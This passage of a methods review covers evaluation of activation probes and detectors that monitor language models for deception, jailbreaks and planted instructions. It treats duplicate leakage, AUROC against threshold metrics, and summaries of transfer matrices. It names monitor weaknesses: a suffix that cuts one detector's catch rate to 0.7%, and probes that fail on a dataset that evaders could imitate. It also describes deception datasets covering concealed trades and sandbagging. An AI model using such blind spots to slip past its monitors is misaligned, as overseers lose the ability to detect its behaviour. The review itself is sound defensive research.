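This reason does not apply to duplicates between datasets. When one copy is in the test set, LODO always keeps the other in the training data, as it did with the near-copied datasets, while five-fold cross-validation keeps it there only about four times in five. If the duplicates did raise only the cross-validation score, removing them would narrow the gap between the two scores.

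The conclusion could still be right for a different reason. Cross-validation scores are almost perfect, so duplicates can raise them only slightly, but removing duplicates could lower the LODO scores. Under LODO, the probe correctly passed about 93.2% of the harmless prompts. If it was right on every duplicate, its accuracy on the remaining 73% was (0.932 − 0.27) / 0.73 = 0.907, so removing the duplicates would lower its accuracy on harmless prompts by up to 2.5 percentage points.

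Another of Fomin's experiments is consistent with this. Leaving all five harmless-only datasets out of training at once, which also removes every copy, lowered accuracy on them by 3.7 points. But this also removed most of the harmless training data, so the copies explain at most part of the drop. Only a rerun on the benchmark without duplicates would settle the question.

### Repeats inside a test set

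Duplicates within a test set can also make a score misleading, even when none of them are in the training data. If a test set contains 500 versions of one request, the score may look precise because it is based on 500 prompts, but it mostly measures how the probe handles that one request.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, ran into this problem when they evaluated detectors on 12 families of malicious prompts. In the released data for one family, all the prompts contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text around it. Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement dataset with 850 distinct requests, 520 from one public collection and 330 from another.

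Their main finding still held on the new set: a detector with a high AUROC can miss most of this family at a strict threshold. For example, one detector caught 11.4% of the original prompts on Llama-2 and 11.2% of the new ones. But AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, while barely changing on the other two models. The variety of requests may not be the only cause of these drops, because the new prompts also reuse surrounding text that nobody had adapted to the new requests.

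A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information such a test set contains. If n examples come in groups of m, and the probe's results on two examples from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

When ρ = 0.5, a test set with ten versions each of 50 requests is equivalent to about 91 independent prompts, while a set of the same size made from a single request is equivalent to about two.

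Examples with different texts may still have identical activations. In *PRISM*, Mehta (2026) sampled ten answers to each query from Llama-3.1-8B. At the first token of the answer, all ten runs gave the same activation vector in 86 of 150 groups. Averaging over the first five tokens cut this to six groups. Comparing the full texts might not have revealed these repeats, since answers that start with the same word can differ later.

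### A procedure for checking overlap

No single step below is enough. The first three search for overlapping examples, the fourth keeps them apart, and the last three look for overlap that the search missed.

1. Search for exact copies. Put every text in lower case, standardise the spaces, and compute a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. This is fast, but changing one word defeats it. It also misses a copied passage inside a longer text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an audit of detectors for planted instructions, instead searches the training data for the first 80 characters of each attack string. That is possible only where developers release their training data, and just two of the detectors came with enough to check.

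2. Compare short runs of words, called n-grams. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a fast approximation of this measure and counts texts as near-duplicates at 0.8 or above. The cut-off suits long prompts better than short statements. "The city of Paris is in France" and its negation share three of eight different three-word runs, a similarity of only 0.375. Long n-grams are no use at all on such sentences, which are too short to contain a run of 13 words.

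3. Look for neighbours in meaning. A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. In the audit in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), one collection of harmful requests had little 13-gram overlap with the other sources, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase there. The weakness of this step is the cut-off, since a loose one flags texts that merely share a topic. Embeddings may also place a statement close to its negation, so the researcher should compare the labels of each match. It is worth repeating the search with the activations that the probe uses. She should look at the closest matches and not only at averages. Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 within datasets and 0.545 between them for text embeddings, and 0.751 and 0.662 for activations, but neither pair of averages would reveal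 a small group of exact copies.

4. Split by group. Everything that shares a question, a person, a city or a pair goes on the same side of the split. To test transfer from city statements to their negations, the researcher could train on half of the cities and test on negated statements about the other half. The cost is data. With half of the cities in training, only about a quarter of Marks and Tegmark's 1,500 conjunctions, or 375, would contain two unseen cities. And a split by city does nothing about a shared template, which requires a test set with a different sentence form.

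5. Train a text-only baseline on the same split. *PARALLAX* (2026) treats a probe's high AUROC as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the AUROC of a classifier that uses text embeddings. Mehta audited a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem had trained to detect when a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested, with a reported accuracy of 95.1%. In a split rebuilt from their code, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in training. A classifier that only counted words reached 96.5%, and still reached 96.0% after Mehta removed the copies and kept related prompts together. So the words alone were enough for the task, and duplicates were not the main reason. A weak baseline is less informative, especially if it sees less text than the model did. In Mehta's own experiments, classifiers that saw only a model's answers had an AUROC of at most 0.68 at telling which of two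 prompts the model had received. Probes on the activations scored 0.96 or more, but they did at least as well on refusals, which suggests that they were detecting the prompt itself.

6. Train a classifier to name the dataset that each example comes from. Fomin's classifier was right 89.1% of the time with final-layer activations, although always naming the largest dataset would be right only 14% of the time. It reached 96.6% with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. A high score means that a probe could use the dataset's identity as a shortcut, but not that it does. Nor can the researcher simply delete the information. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, rising by 21.4 on one dataset and falling by 34.4 on another. The classifier's mistakes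 are useful as well, because two datasets that it often confuses may belong to one family.

7. Plot accuracy against distance to the nearest training example. If accuracy is high for close neighbours and falls steadily with distance, the average depends heavily on how many close neighbours the test set contains. With opposite-label pairs, the curve may start low and rise. Distant examples may simply be harder, however, so a slope is not proof of memorisation. A simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example helps to show how much memorisation could achieve. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) applies this comparison to classifiers that recognise malicious software from pictures of its code. Removing near-duplicates cost a neural network 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage. A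 nearest-neighbour classifier lost at least 16.8 points on every dataset where accuracy fell, so the network had learned more than how to match copies. Removing duplicates also changed the mix of classes in the test sets, which can shift accuracy without any change in the classifier.

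## Scoring one test: AUROC or accuracy at a threshold

Running a probe on one target dataset produces a list of scores and labels, which the researcher has to reduce to a single number for one cell of the transfer matrix. The usual choices are AUROC and accuracy at a threshold. On the same list, a probe can look successful by one measure and little better than guessing by the other.

### Why AUROC counts pairs

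AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of positive examples flagged, against the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of negative examples flagged, as the threshold is lowered. The threshold starts above every score, so the curve starts at the bottom left, where the probe flags nothing. It ends at the top right, where the probe flags everything.

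Take the six texts from the first section, with scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 for the deceptive texts and 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 for the honest ones. Each time the threshold passes an honest text, the curve moves a third of the way to the right. Its height at that moment is the share of deceptive texts already flagged, which is 1/3 at the first honest text and 1 at the other two. The area is therefore 1/3 × (1/3 + 1 + 1) = 7/9, or 0.78. Each height is also the share of positives that outscore one particular negative, so averaging the heights gives the share of all positive-negative pairs in the right order. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as

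AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a random positive and s⁻ the score of a random negative.

The formula contains no threshold. Adding a constant c to every score changes nothing, because s⁺ + c > s⁻ + c exactly when s⁺ > s⁻. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as converting them to probabilities. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, conclude that AUROC describes an ideally calibrated version of a scoring system, which may differ a good deal from the scores the system actually produces. (A system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive.)

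### One ranking, two accuracies

Suppose a probe's scores on its source dataset are normally distributed within each class, with a mean of +1 for positives, a mean of −1 for negatives, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the threshold is 0, a positive scores above it with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, and a negative scores below it with the same probability, so accuracy is 0.84. The class means are two standard deviations apart, so, as before, the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

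On the target dataset, every score is 2 higher. This could easily happen with a linear probe, because a new prompt format that adds the same vector v to every activation changes every score by w · v. The positives now centre on 3 and the negatives on 1, and AUROC is still 0.92. But at a threshold of 0 the probe flags 99.9% of the positives and 84% of the negatives, so balanced accuracy is (0.999 + 0.159)/2 = 0.58.

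If every score had fallen by 2 instead, balanced accuracy would also be 0.58, but the probe would miss 84% of the positives and raise almost no false alarms. In both cases, moving the threshold by 2 restores the original balanced accuracy of 0.84.

*REDE* (2026), a study of cancer diagnosis from gene activity, explains that a change of laboratory platform can move both classes across a fixed boundary while preserving their ranking, so accuracy can fall while AUROC stays the same. The two scores can also differ widely without a change of dataset. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a neural network tested within two health surveys had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.84 but balanced accuracies of only 0.58 and 0.57.

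### When nearly every example has the same label

Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe works. If 95% of a target's examples are positive, a probe that gives every text the same high score labels them all positive and gets an accuracy of 0.95. The probe's AUROC is 0.5, because every positive-negative pair is tied. Its balanced accuracy is also 0.5, because it gets all the positives right and all the negatives wrong.

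Fomin's benchmark includes BIPIA, a dataset of emails, code and tables in which 95.3% of prompts contain a planted instruction. When Fomin left BIPIA out of training, the probe classified 63.1% of it correctly at a threshold of 0.5, far below the 95.3% that flagging every prompt would achieve. The probe's AUROC was 0.655, so it ranked the prompts somewhat better than chance. On WildJailbreak, which is about 91% malicious, accuracy was 78.6%, again worse than flagging every prompt. A reader who compared these accuracies with 50% would misjudge both. Flores and colleagues warn that accuracies on samples with different shares of positives are usually not comparable.

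Some papers use F1 instead, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 doesn't count true negatives, but it still depends heavily on the share of positives. Flagging all of BIPIA would give an F1 of 0.976. In the worked example before the shift, the TPR is 0.84 and the FPR is 0.16. With the same probe and threshold, F1 is 0.84 if half the examples are positive but 0.10 if 1.1% are.

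AUROC is undefined on a single-class dataset, where every example has the same label, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. Accuracy on such a dataset equals the TPR if all the examples are positive, or 1 minus the FPR if all are negative. Fomin's probe scored 42.8% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, and 99.6% on Dolly, which contains only ordinary instructions. The Dolly score is impressive only when read with the HarmBench score, because a probe that never flagged anything would score 100% on Dolly.

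### What each threshold assumes

A thresholded score means little unless the paper states which data were used to set the threshold. A source threshold uses only training data, while a target-tuned threshold uses labelled examples from the target. Other thresholds fall between these two, using unlabelled target data or target data known to be harmless.

The table applies five thresholds to the worked example after the shift, with half the examples positive.

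| Threshold | Needed from the target | Value | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source default | Nothing | 0 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Flags 5% of source negatives | Nothing | 0.645 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Median target score | Unlabelled examples and the share of positives | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Flags 5% of target negatives | Harmless examples | 2.645 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
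| Target-tuned | Labelled examples of both classes | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

A threshold chosen on the source data relies on target scores falling in the same range as source scores. When they do not, a threshold meant to flag 5% of negatives can flag 64%.

The median works perfectly here only because half of the examples are positive. If 10% were positive, it would still flag half of the examples, including at least 44% of the negatives. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the median in a related way, to choose which texts to send to a language-model classifier that uses more compute. The system sends the texts the probe is least certain about, which it takes to be those with scores closest to the median instead of 0.5, because the probe's probabilities are imperfectly calibrated. The paper's test sets were built to be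 half positive, but real traffic usually isn't.

Setting a threshold on harmless target data requires knowing that the data are harmless, and the data must resemble the harmless data the probe will later score. A threshold set this way controls only the rate of false alarms and doesn't guarantee any particular TPR.

Target-tuned thresholds assume the most, and they require splitting the target data, because choosing and testing a threshold on the same examples inflates the score. With that split, a target-tuned threshold is a useful diagnostic even when nobody could set one in practice. If accuracy recovers, the source threshold was in the wrong place, and if accuracy stays low, the probe ranks the target examples poorly.

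### How far thresholds drift between datasets

Fomin also looked for the best threshold on each left-out dataset, apparently judged by F1. On the probability scale, it ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset (a small collection of prompts) to 0.73 on jayavibhav (a larger one). In raw scores, that is about −4.6 to +1.0.

The range doesn't show how much the default threshold of 0.5 lowered the scores. On jayavibhav, the default lowered F1 by less than one point, so the threshold was not the main reason that accuracy there was only 69%. On BIPIA, it lowered F1 by 17 points, but 95% of that dataset is malicious, so a threshold low enough to flag nearly everything would give a high F1 even with a poor ranking. Deepset is better evidence of a misplaced threshold. Only 37% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of just 0.54, yet the default still lowered F1 by 8 points.

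Fomin pooled the predictions from all the left-out datasets and found that a single threshold of 0.01 gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 for the default. But finding the 0.01 threshold required labels from the left-out datasets, so nobody could have chosen it from the training data.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured drift in false alarms. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, then counted how often the detectors flagged harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with a bank of harmless and malicious reference prompts. Its FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2% across the four language models tested. A linear probe had an FPR of 19.8% on Llama-2 and between 12.4% and 16.6% on the other three models.

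Some deviation from 5% is expected with only 200 calibration prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely raise the rate above about 9%. When they set the MTK threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so sample size does not explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because Dolly also supplied some of the harmless reference data for both MTK and the linear probe. Its prompts got lower scores than real users' messages, so a threshold based on them was too low.

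Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the FPR close to 5%, but it lowered the linear probe's average TPR over the 12 attack families from 0.954 to 0.705 on Llama-2 and from 0.765 to 0.403 on Vicuna. The earlier TPRs had come with an FPR far above the stated 5%. Comparing two probes by TPR therefore requires the FPR each one actually had on the target, as well as the FPR its threshold was meant to give.

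Resetting the threshold cannot fix a bad ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* tests this with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. It trained probes on five language models with 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. On a broad test set, AUROC was at least 0.996, and the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts. On 70 matched pairs, AUROC was between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

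The study then reset the thresholds using labelled pairs and tested them on other pairs. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.77 on Qwen 2.5 32B. Part of the failure therefore came from the original thresholds, but much of it remained even with the best thresholds the labels could give.

Other types of probe had the opposite problem. With the same training data and threshold rule, logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers flagged at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A paper that reported only false alarms or only detections could have made either group of probes look good.

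Research on facial expressions also shows thresholded scores falling much more than AUROC on new data. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, trained a neural network to detect individual facial movements, holding out each of five datasets in turn and keeping the threshold at 0.5. On the held-out datasets, F1 for eyelid tightening fell by an average of 0.386, while AUROC fell by only 0.027. For upper-lip raising, the average falls were 0.472 and 0.071. Misplaced thresholds do not explain all of the difference between the two scores. Upper-lip raising appears in 65% of the images in one dataset and 1.1% in another, and a change that large can sharply lower F1 by itself. The experiment covers only one model.

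### Detection at a low false-positive rate

An FPR of 16% is too high for a monitor that checks millions of harmless conversations, so many researchers report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 5%. These points are at the left-hand edge of the ROC curve, whereas AUROC measures the area under the whole curve.

In the worked example, an AUROC of 0.92 goes with a TPR of 0.64 at an FPR of 5% and 0.37 at 1%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, even an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only 0.50 at an FPR of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap with probes trained on synthetic data to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. The best language-model classifier caught 55%.

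McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language-model classifiers they tested could serve as standalone monitors where false alarms directly affect users. But they argue that an FPR of 20% to 40% can be acceptable if the probe is a first filter that uses little compute and a flag only sends the conversation to a better classifier. Their probes caught far more positives at those rates than at a 1% FPR, so reporting TPR at 1% FPR would greatly understate the usefulness of a probe meant for this role.

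Real scores can be far from bell-shaped. In Tehabsim and colleagues' data, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one attack family with Llama-3, yet it caught only 0.2% of the prompts at a threshold meant for a 5% FPR. The actual FPR was 3.2%, and bell curves with the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 0.55 at that rate. The prompts in this family all contained the same request, but the repetition does not explain the misses, because MTK caught only 0.7% of the replacement set, which had 850 distinct requests. MTK caught 96.9% when Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix, a string of text added to each of these prompts to get past the model's safety training, so the suffix seems to be responsible. A family's TPR depends on where its scores lie relative to the threshold and how tightly they cluster. If every attack scored just above 92% of the harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.92, but the TPR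 would be 0 at an FPR of 5% and 1 at an FPR of 9%.

Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where the TPR for the same family jumped from 0.114 to 1.000 as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a curve this steep, a TPR at one fixed FPR is almost arbitrary. Reporting the TPR at several rates would show the jump.

The choice of score can also change which detector looks best. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUROC over the 12 families than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938) and a higher TPR at the 5% setting (0.742 against 0.683), but the linear probe had a higher TPR at the 1% setting (0.416 against 0.174). Gao also reports a case where the scores disagree, for a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training the probe to do well at low FPRs reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to keep the FPR to at most 10%, however, its TPR rose from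 0.778 to 0.811 and its actual FPR fell. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already inspected, and a version aimed at a 5% FPR did worse than the original.

### How many harmless examples a low rate needs

A threshold for a low FPR is hard to set reliably because it depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. Suppose a researcher sets her threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The true FPR will exceed 5% if none of the m examples comes from the top 5% of harmless scores, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. To keep that risk below 5%, she needs at least 59 examples, as Gao calculates. For an FPR of 1% and the same 5% risk, the same calculation gives 299.

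With few examples, a threshold has to be conservative to meet this standard. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold, and meeting the 5% limit meant setting it at the highest of their scores. At that threshold, an activation probe with an AUROC of 0.945 caught only 50% of the positives. But its actual FPR on the test set was 1.0%, and bell-curve score distributions with the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 0.47 at that FPR. The low detection rate is therefore due more to the conservative threshold than to an unusual weakness in the ranking.

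The calculation also assumes that the harmless calibration examples resemble those in the test. In Gao's experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face planted instructions, a threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). Both sets of cases came from the same benchmark, yet Gao puts the probability of a result this bad by chance below 0.2%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Gao counted an AgentDojo case as a false alarm if any safe attempt among its ten runs triggered the probe. If a probe has a 5% chance of flagging each of ten independent harmless attempts, it will flag at least one 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. A paper that sets its threshold per attempt, per message or per token should not present the resulting rate as the share of conversations with a false alarm.

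Even the code that sets the threshold can change the headline result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1% for their deception probe. *Did You Lie?* re-examined the probe, and after AISI corrected a discrepancy in the released threshold-setting code, the TPR was 73.2%.

### Ranking well and working as shipped

The case for AUROC is that it measures the signal a probe finds in the activations without penalizing a uniform shift in scores, which is often easy to correct. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents deception similarly in sales emails and in role-play has little reason to care that every score on the emails is 2 higher, because an offset doesn't mean the signal is missing. AUROC also lets her compare targets with different shares of positives, which accuracy and F1 do not.

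The case for thresholded scores is that a monitor has to make decisions, and whoever installs it may have to set the threshold without labelled lies from the new setting, and possibly without time to collect harmless examples. *Beyond Agreement* (2026), a study of software that proposes biomedical terms for human curators to check, shows that better ranking can do little to improve decisions at a threshold set in advance. On datasets left out of training, its method raised AUROC from 0.791 to about 0.85. But when thresholds were chosen on the source data so that 95% of accepted terms would be correct, only 90% to 91% were correct on the new datasets, hardly more than the 89% achieved by the simpler method.

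Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone will be able to reset the threshold. If a company will collect a few hundred harmless conversations before turning the monitor on, a test with a source threshold is too pessimistic, and the TPR at a threshold set on harmless target data is closer to what the company will get. If the probe will run on new data with its threshold unchanged, the source threshold is the fair test. If a monitor applies a single threshold to a mixed stream of emails, code and chat, computing AUROC separately on each dataset hides differences in score level between datasets, which a pooled AUROC can reveal.

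Balanced accuracy suits a test with a fixed threshold and unequal classes, but it weights missed lies and false alarms equally and can hide which error is occurring. It also doesn't account for how rare positives will be in use. With a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16, balanced accuracy is 0.84, but if one conversation in a hundred is deceptive, about 95% of the flagged conversations will be honest.

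A balanced accuracy near 0.5 is also ambiguous. The drop that AISI found between prompted and trained liars could mean that the detectors no longer ranked lies above honest replies, or that the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Reporting the TPR and FPR as well would reveal a shift that pushed most replies to one side of the threshold. The AUROC would show whether the detectors still ranked lies above honest replies or had even reversed the ranking, which a uniform shift cannot cause.

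## Averaging the matrix or reporting its worst case

A researcher with K datasets gets K(K − 1) transfer scores, but an abstract usually has space for only one or two numbers. Her choice of summary can affect which of two methods looks better, and can hide a failure that another summary would reveal.

### The usual summaries

Let s(i, j) be the score of a probe trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j. The summaries below leave out the diagonal, except for the last, which uses it for comparison.

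| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Off-diagonal mean | Sum of s(i, j) over all cells with i ≠ j, divided by K(K − 1) |
| Row mean for source i | Sum of s(i, j) over the other datasets j, divided by K − 1 |
| Column mean for target j | Sum of s(i, j) over the other datasets i, divided by K − 1 |
| Median | Average of the two middle cells after sorting (K(K − 1) is always even) |
| Minimum | Lowest s(i, j) with i ≠ j |
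| Share above a bar b | Number of cells with s(i, j) > b, divided by K(K − 1) |
| Relative score, for AUROC | (s(i, j) − 0.5) / (s(j, j) − 0.5) |

The relative score is 1 if the transferred probe does as well as one trained on the target, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it reverses the ranking.

Suppose the researcher compares two probing methods on four datasets. Method A scores 0.95 in nine of the 12 off-diagonal cells and 0.50 in the other three, which all have dataset 4 as their target. Method B scores 0.80 in every cell.

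| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Off-diagonal mean | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of cells above 0.75 | 75% | 100% |
| Share of cells above 0.90 | 75% | 0% |
| Lowest row mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lowest column mean | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A has the higher mean and median, but B has the higher minimum. Either method can have the larger share of scores above a threshold, depending on the threshold. The row means are the most misleading here. Three of A's sources average (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50)/3 = 0.80 and the fourth averages 0.95, so a paper that listed only the average for each source would make A look at least as good as B everywhere. The column means show that A fails completely on dataset 4.

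Whether the mean or the minimum is the better summary depends on where the probe will be used. If a share p of the texts it is run on resemble dataset 4 and the rest resemble the other datasets, A's average score is 0.95 − 0.45p, which is above 0.80 as long as p is less than a third. Using the off-diagonal mean in effect sets p to a quarter, only because the researcher collected four datasets. But if the probe is meant to catch people who try to evade it, they may learn to write texts like those in dataset 4, in which case the minimum is the better guide.

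### Scores relative to a probe trained on the target

A low score is easier to interpret next to the score of a probe trained on the same target. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives both scores for three deception datasets. The last two columns below are calculated from its AUROCs.

| Target | Transferred probe | Probe trained on target | Plain ratio | Relative score |
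|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The plain ratio makes the sandbagging result look fairly good, but a probe that guessed at random would also get a ratio of 0.5/0.869 = 0.58. The relative score corrects for this. The comparison is imperfect because the probes trained on the targets used only the 100 directions in which the activations vary most, while the transferred probes used the full activations.

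Relative scores become unreliable when the target-trained probe is close to chance. If that probe has an AUROC of 0.55, raising the transferred probe's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.55 raises the relative score from 0.6 to 1.

Percentage gains can mislead in a similar way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets. Its baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165 across datasets. Choosing the best of a set of more specialised probes for each dataset, after seeing the results, raised the mean to 0.797. The mean therefore rose by 16%, but the paper reports a gain of 20.5%, presumably the average of the ten percentage gains. Such an average gives extra weight to datasets where the baseline did badly. On one dataset the gain was over 86%, so the baseline there must have scored below 0.54, since AUROC cannot exceed 1.

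### When a mean near 0.5 hides reversed cells

If half the cells in a matrix are at 0.80 and half are at 0.20, the mean is 0.50, the same as if every probe performed at chance. But the scores in the mixed matrix contain a lot of information about the labels, half of it with the wrong sign. A reversed probe causes a different problem for a monitor than a useless one, because it sends honest texts to reviewers ahead of deceptive ones.

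The deception probes on five small models from the first section show a real reversal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. An August 2026 experiment recalculated nine of the paper's AUROCs from the released scores and matched them exactly. It then used three of the paper's datasets to train and test new probes on smaller models.

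- Role-play has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues.
- Insider trading has 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues. In the deceptive ones, the model conceals an illegal trade.
- Sandbagging has 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues, in which the model answers multiple-choice questions.

The five models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each processed the responses the 70B model wrote. The experimenter took activations from a layer 27.5% of the way through the model, averaged them over the response tokens, and fitted a logistic regression. Each model has six off-diagonal cells, which makes 30 transfer tests.

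The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples, depending on the model, and 0.468 over the transfer tests, 11 of which scored below 0.5. The worst results came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging:

| Model | Role-play to sandbagging | With the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
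| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

These five scores average 0.21, so the other 25 must average about 0.52. The overall mean of 0.468 combines one strongly reversed pair of datasets with a group of results that is, on average, barely better than guessing, so it doesn't describe either well.

Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of s into 1 − s, as in the last column. But a researcher needs labels from the target to know whether to flip the sign, because unlabelled scores don't show which end of the ranking is deceptive. A few labels would usually be enough. If the AUROC is 0.20, a random pair of one deceptive and one honest text is in the wrong order 80% of the time, and a majority of five independent pairs would reveal the reversal 94% of the time. But the flipped score is no longer a test on an unseen dataset, because she used target labels to build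 the classifier. She also can't flip the role-play probe permanently, because its score of about 0.94 on held-out role-play dialogues with Llama-3.1-8B would become 0.06.

Flipping every cell below 0.5 also creates a bias, because no cell can then score below chance and random noise can only raise the mean. It is safer to leave the scores unchanged and report how many cells are below 0.5, perhaps with the average absolute distance from 0.5. That distance is 0.30 in the invented matrix above and would be close to 0 for a matrix of probes at chance.

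The cause of the reversal is unknown. The role-play dataset contains free-form dialogue and the sandbagging dataset contains multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned stylistic features that match the opposite label in the other dataset. Within the sandbagging dataset, every model's probe scored at least 0.99, even the 1B model's, which also suggests a shortcut. The results don't contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because the small models were reading another model's lies rather than generating their own.

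### Why 30 tests are not 30 independent transfers

The 30 tests cover only six pairs of datasets, each repeated on five models. The texts and labels are the same for every model, and three of the models belong to the Llama family. If a quirk of the sandbagging questions reverses the probe on one model, it may well do so on the others. If results for the same pair had a correlation of 0.9, then by the effective-sample-size formula from the section on near-duplicates, the 30 tests would carry roughly as much information as 30/(1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 6.5 independent ones.

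Even the six pairs are not independent, because each dataset is the source in two of them and the target in two others. Replacing sandbagging with another dataset would change four of the six pairs, and so 20 of the 30 tests. The standard errors on the reversed cells, 0.012 to 0.016, came from resampling the dialogues. They show that the reversal is not due to the particular dialogues sampled, but they don't measure how often a new pair of deception datasets would produce a reversal.

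Cells overlap more directly when one test set contains another. Goyal and colleagues scored their probes on a set of transcripts in which a model answers under pressure from a user with harmful intent, and again on the subset whose replies begin with "no" or a phrase such as "I don't". Both results are informative, but an average that included both would count the subset's transcripts twice.

### One weak target in a good average

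The choice of summary hardly matters for *TriLens*. Yang and colleagues trained a hallucination detector on each of four question-answering benchmarks and tested it on the other three. The detector's inputs measure how uncertain the model's predictions are at each layer. The 12 off-diagonal cells averaged 0.848 and were all above 0.79, so the worst case was less than 0.06 below the mean. The row means were also close, ranging from 0.826 for TriviaQA to 0.863 for SQuAD2.

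Two older detectors had off-diagonal means of 0.738 and 0.678. TriLens beat both in all 12 off-diagonal cells and also on the diagonal. Because it won every cell, switching between the mean, the median, the minimum and the share above any threshold cannot reverse the ranking, though it could produce a tie. This is stronger evidence for TriLens than its higher mean. The evidence covers only four English question-answering benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues treat the matrix as a diagnostic, not as proof of universal generalisation.

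The choice matters much more in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Cho, Wu and colleagues trained probes to detect correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested them on four other datasets. On HaluEval, the probes scored below chance for all six models with published per-dataset results. They left HaluEval out of their cross-domain average. The table recalculates the means with and without it.

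| Model | Mean of SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER | HaluEval | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.693 | 0.237 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.647 | 0.325 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.631 | 0.181 | 0.519 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.558 | 0.472 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.558 | 0.215 | 0.472 |
| GPT-2 | 0.510 | 0.266 | 0.449 |

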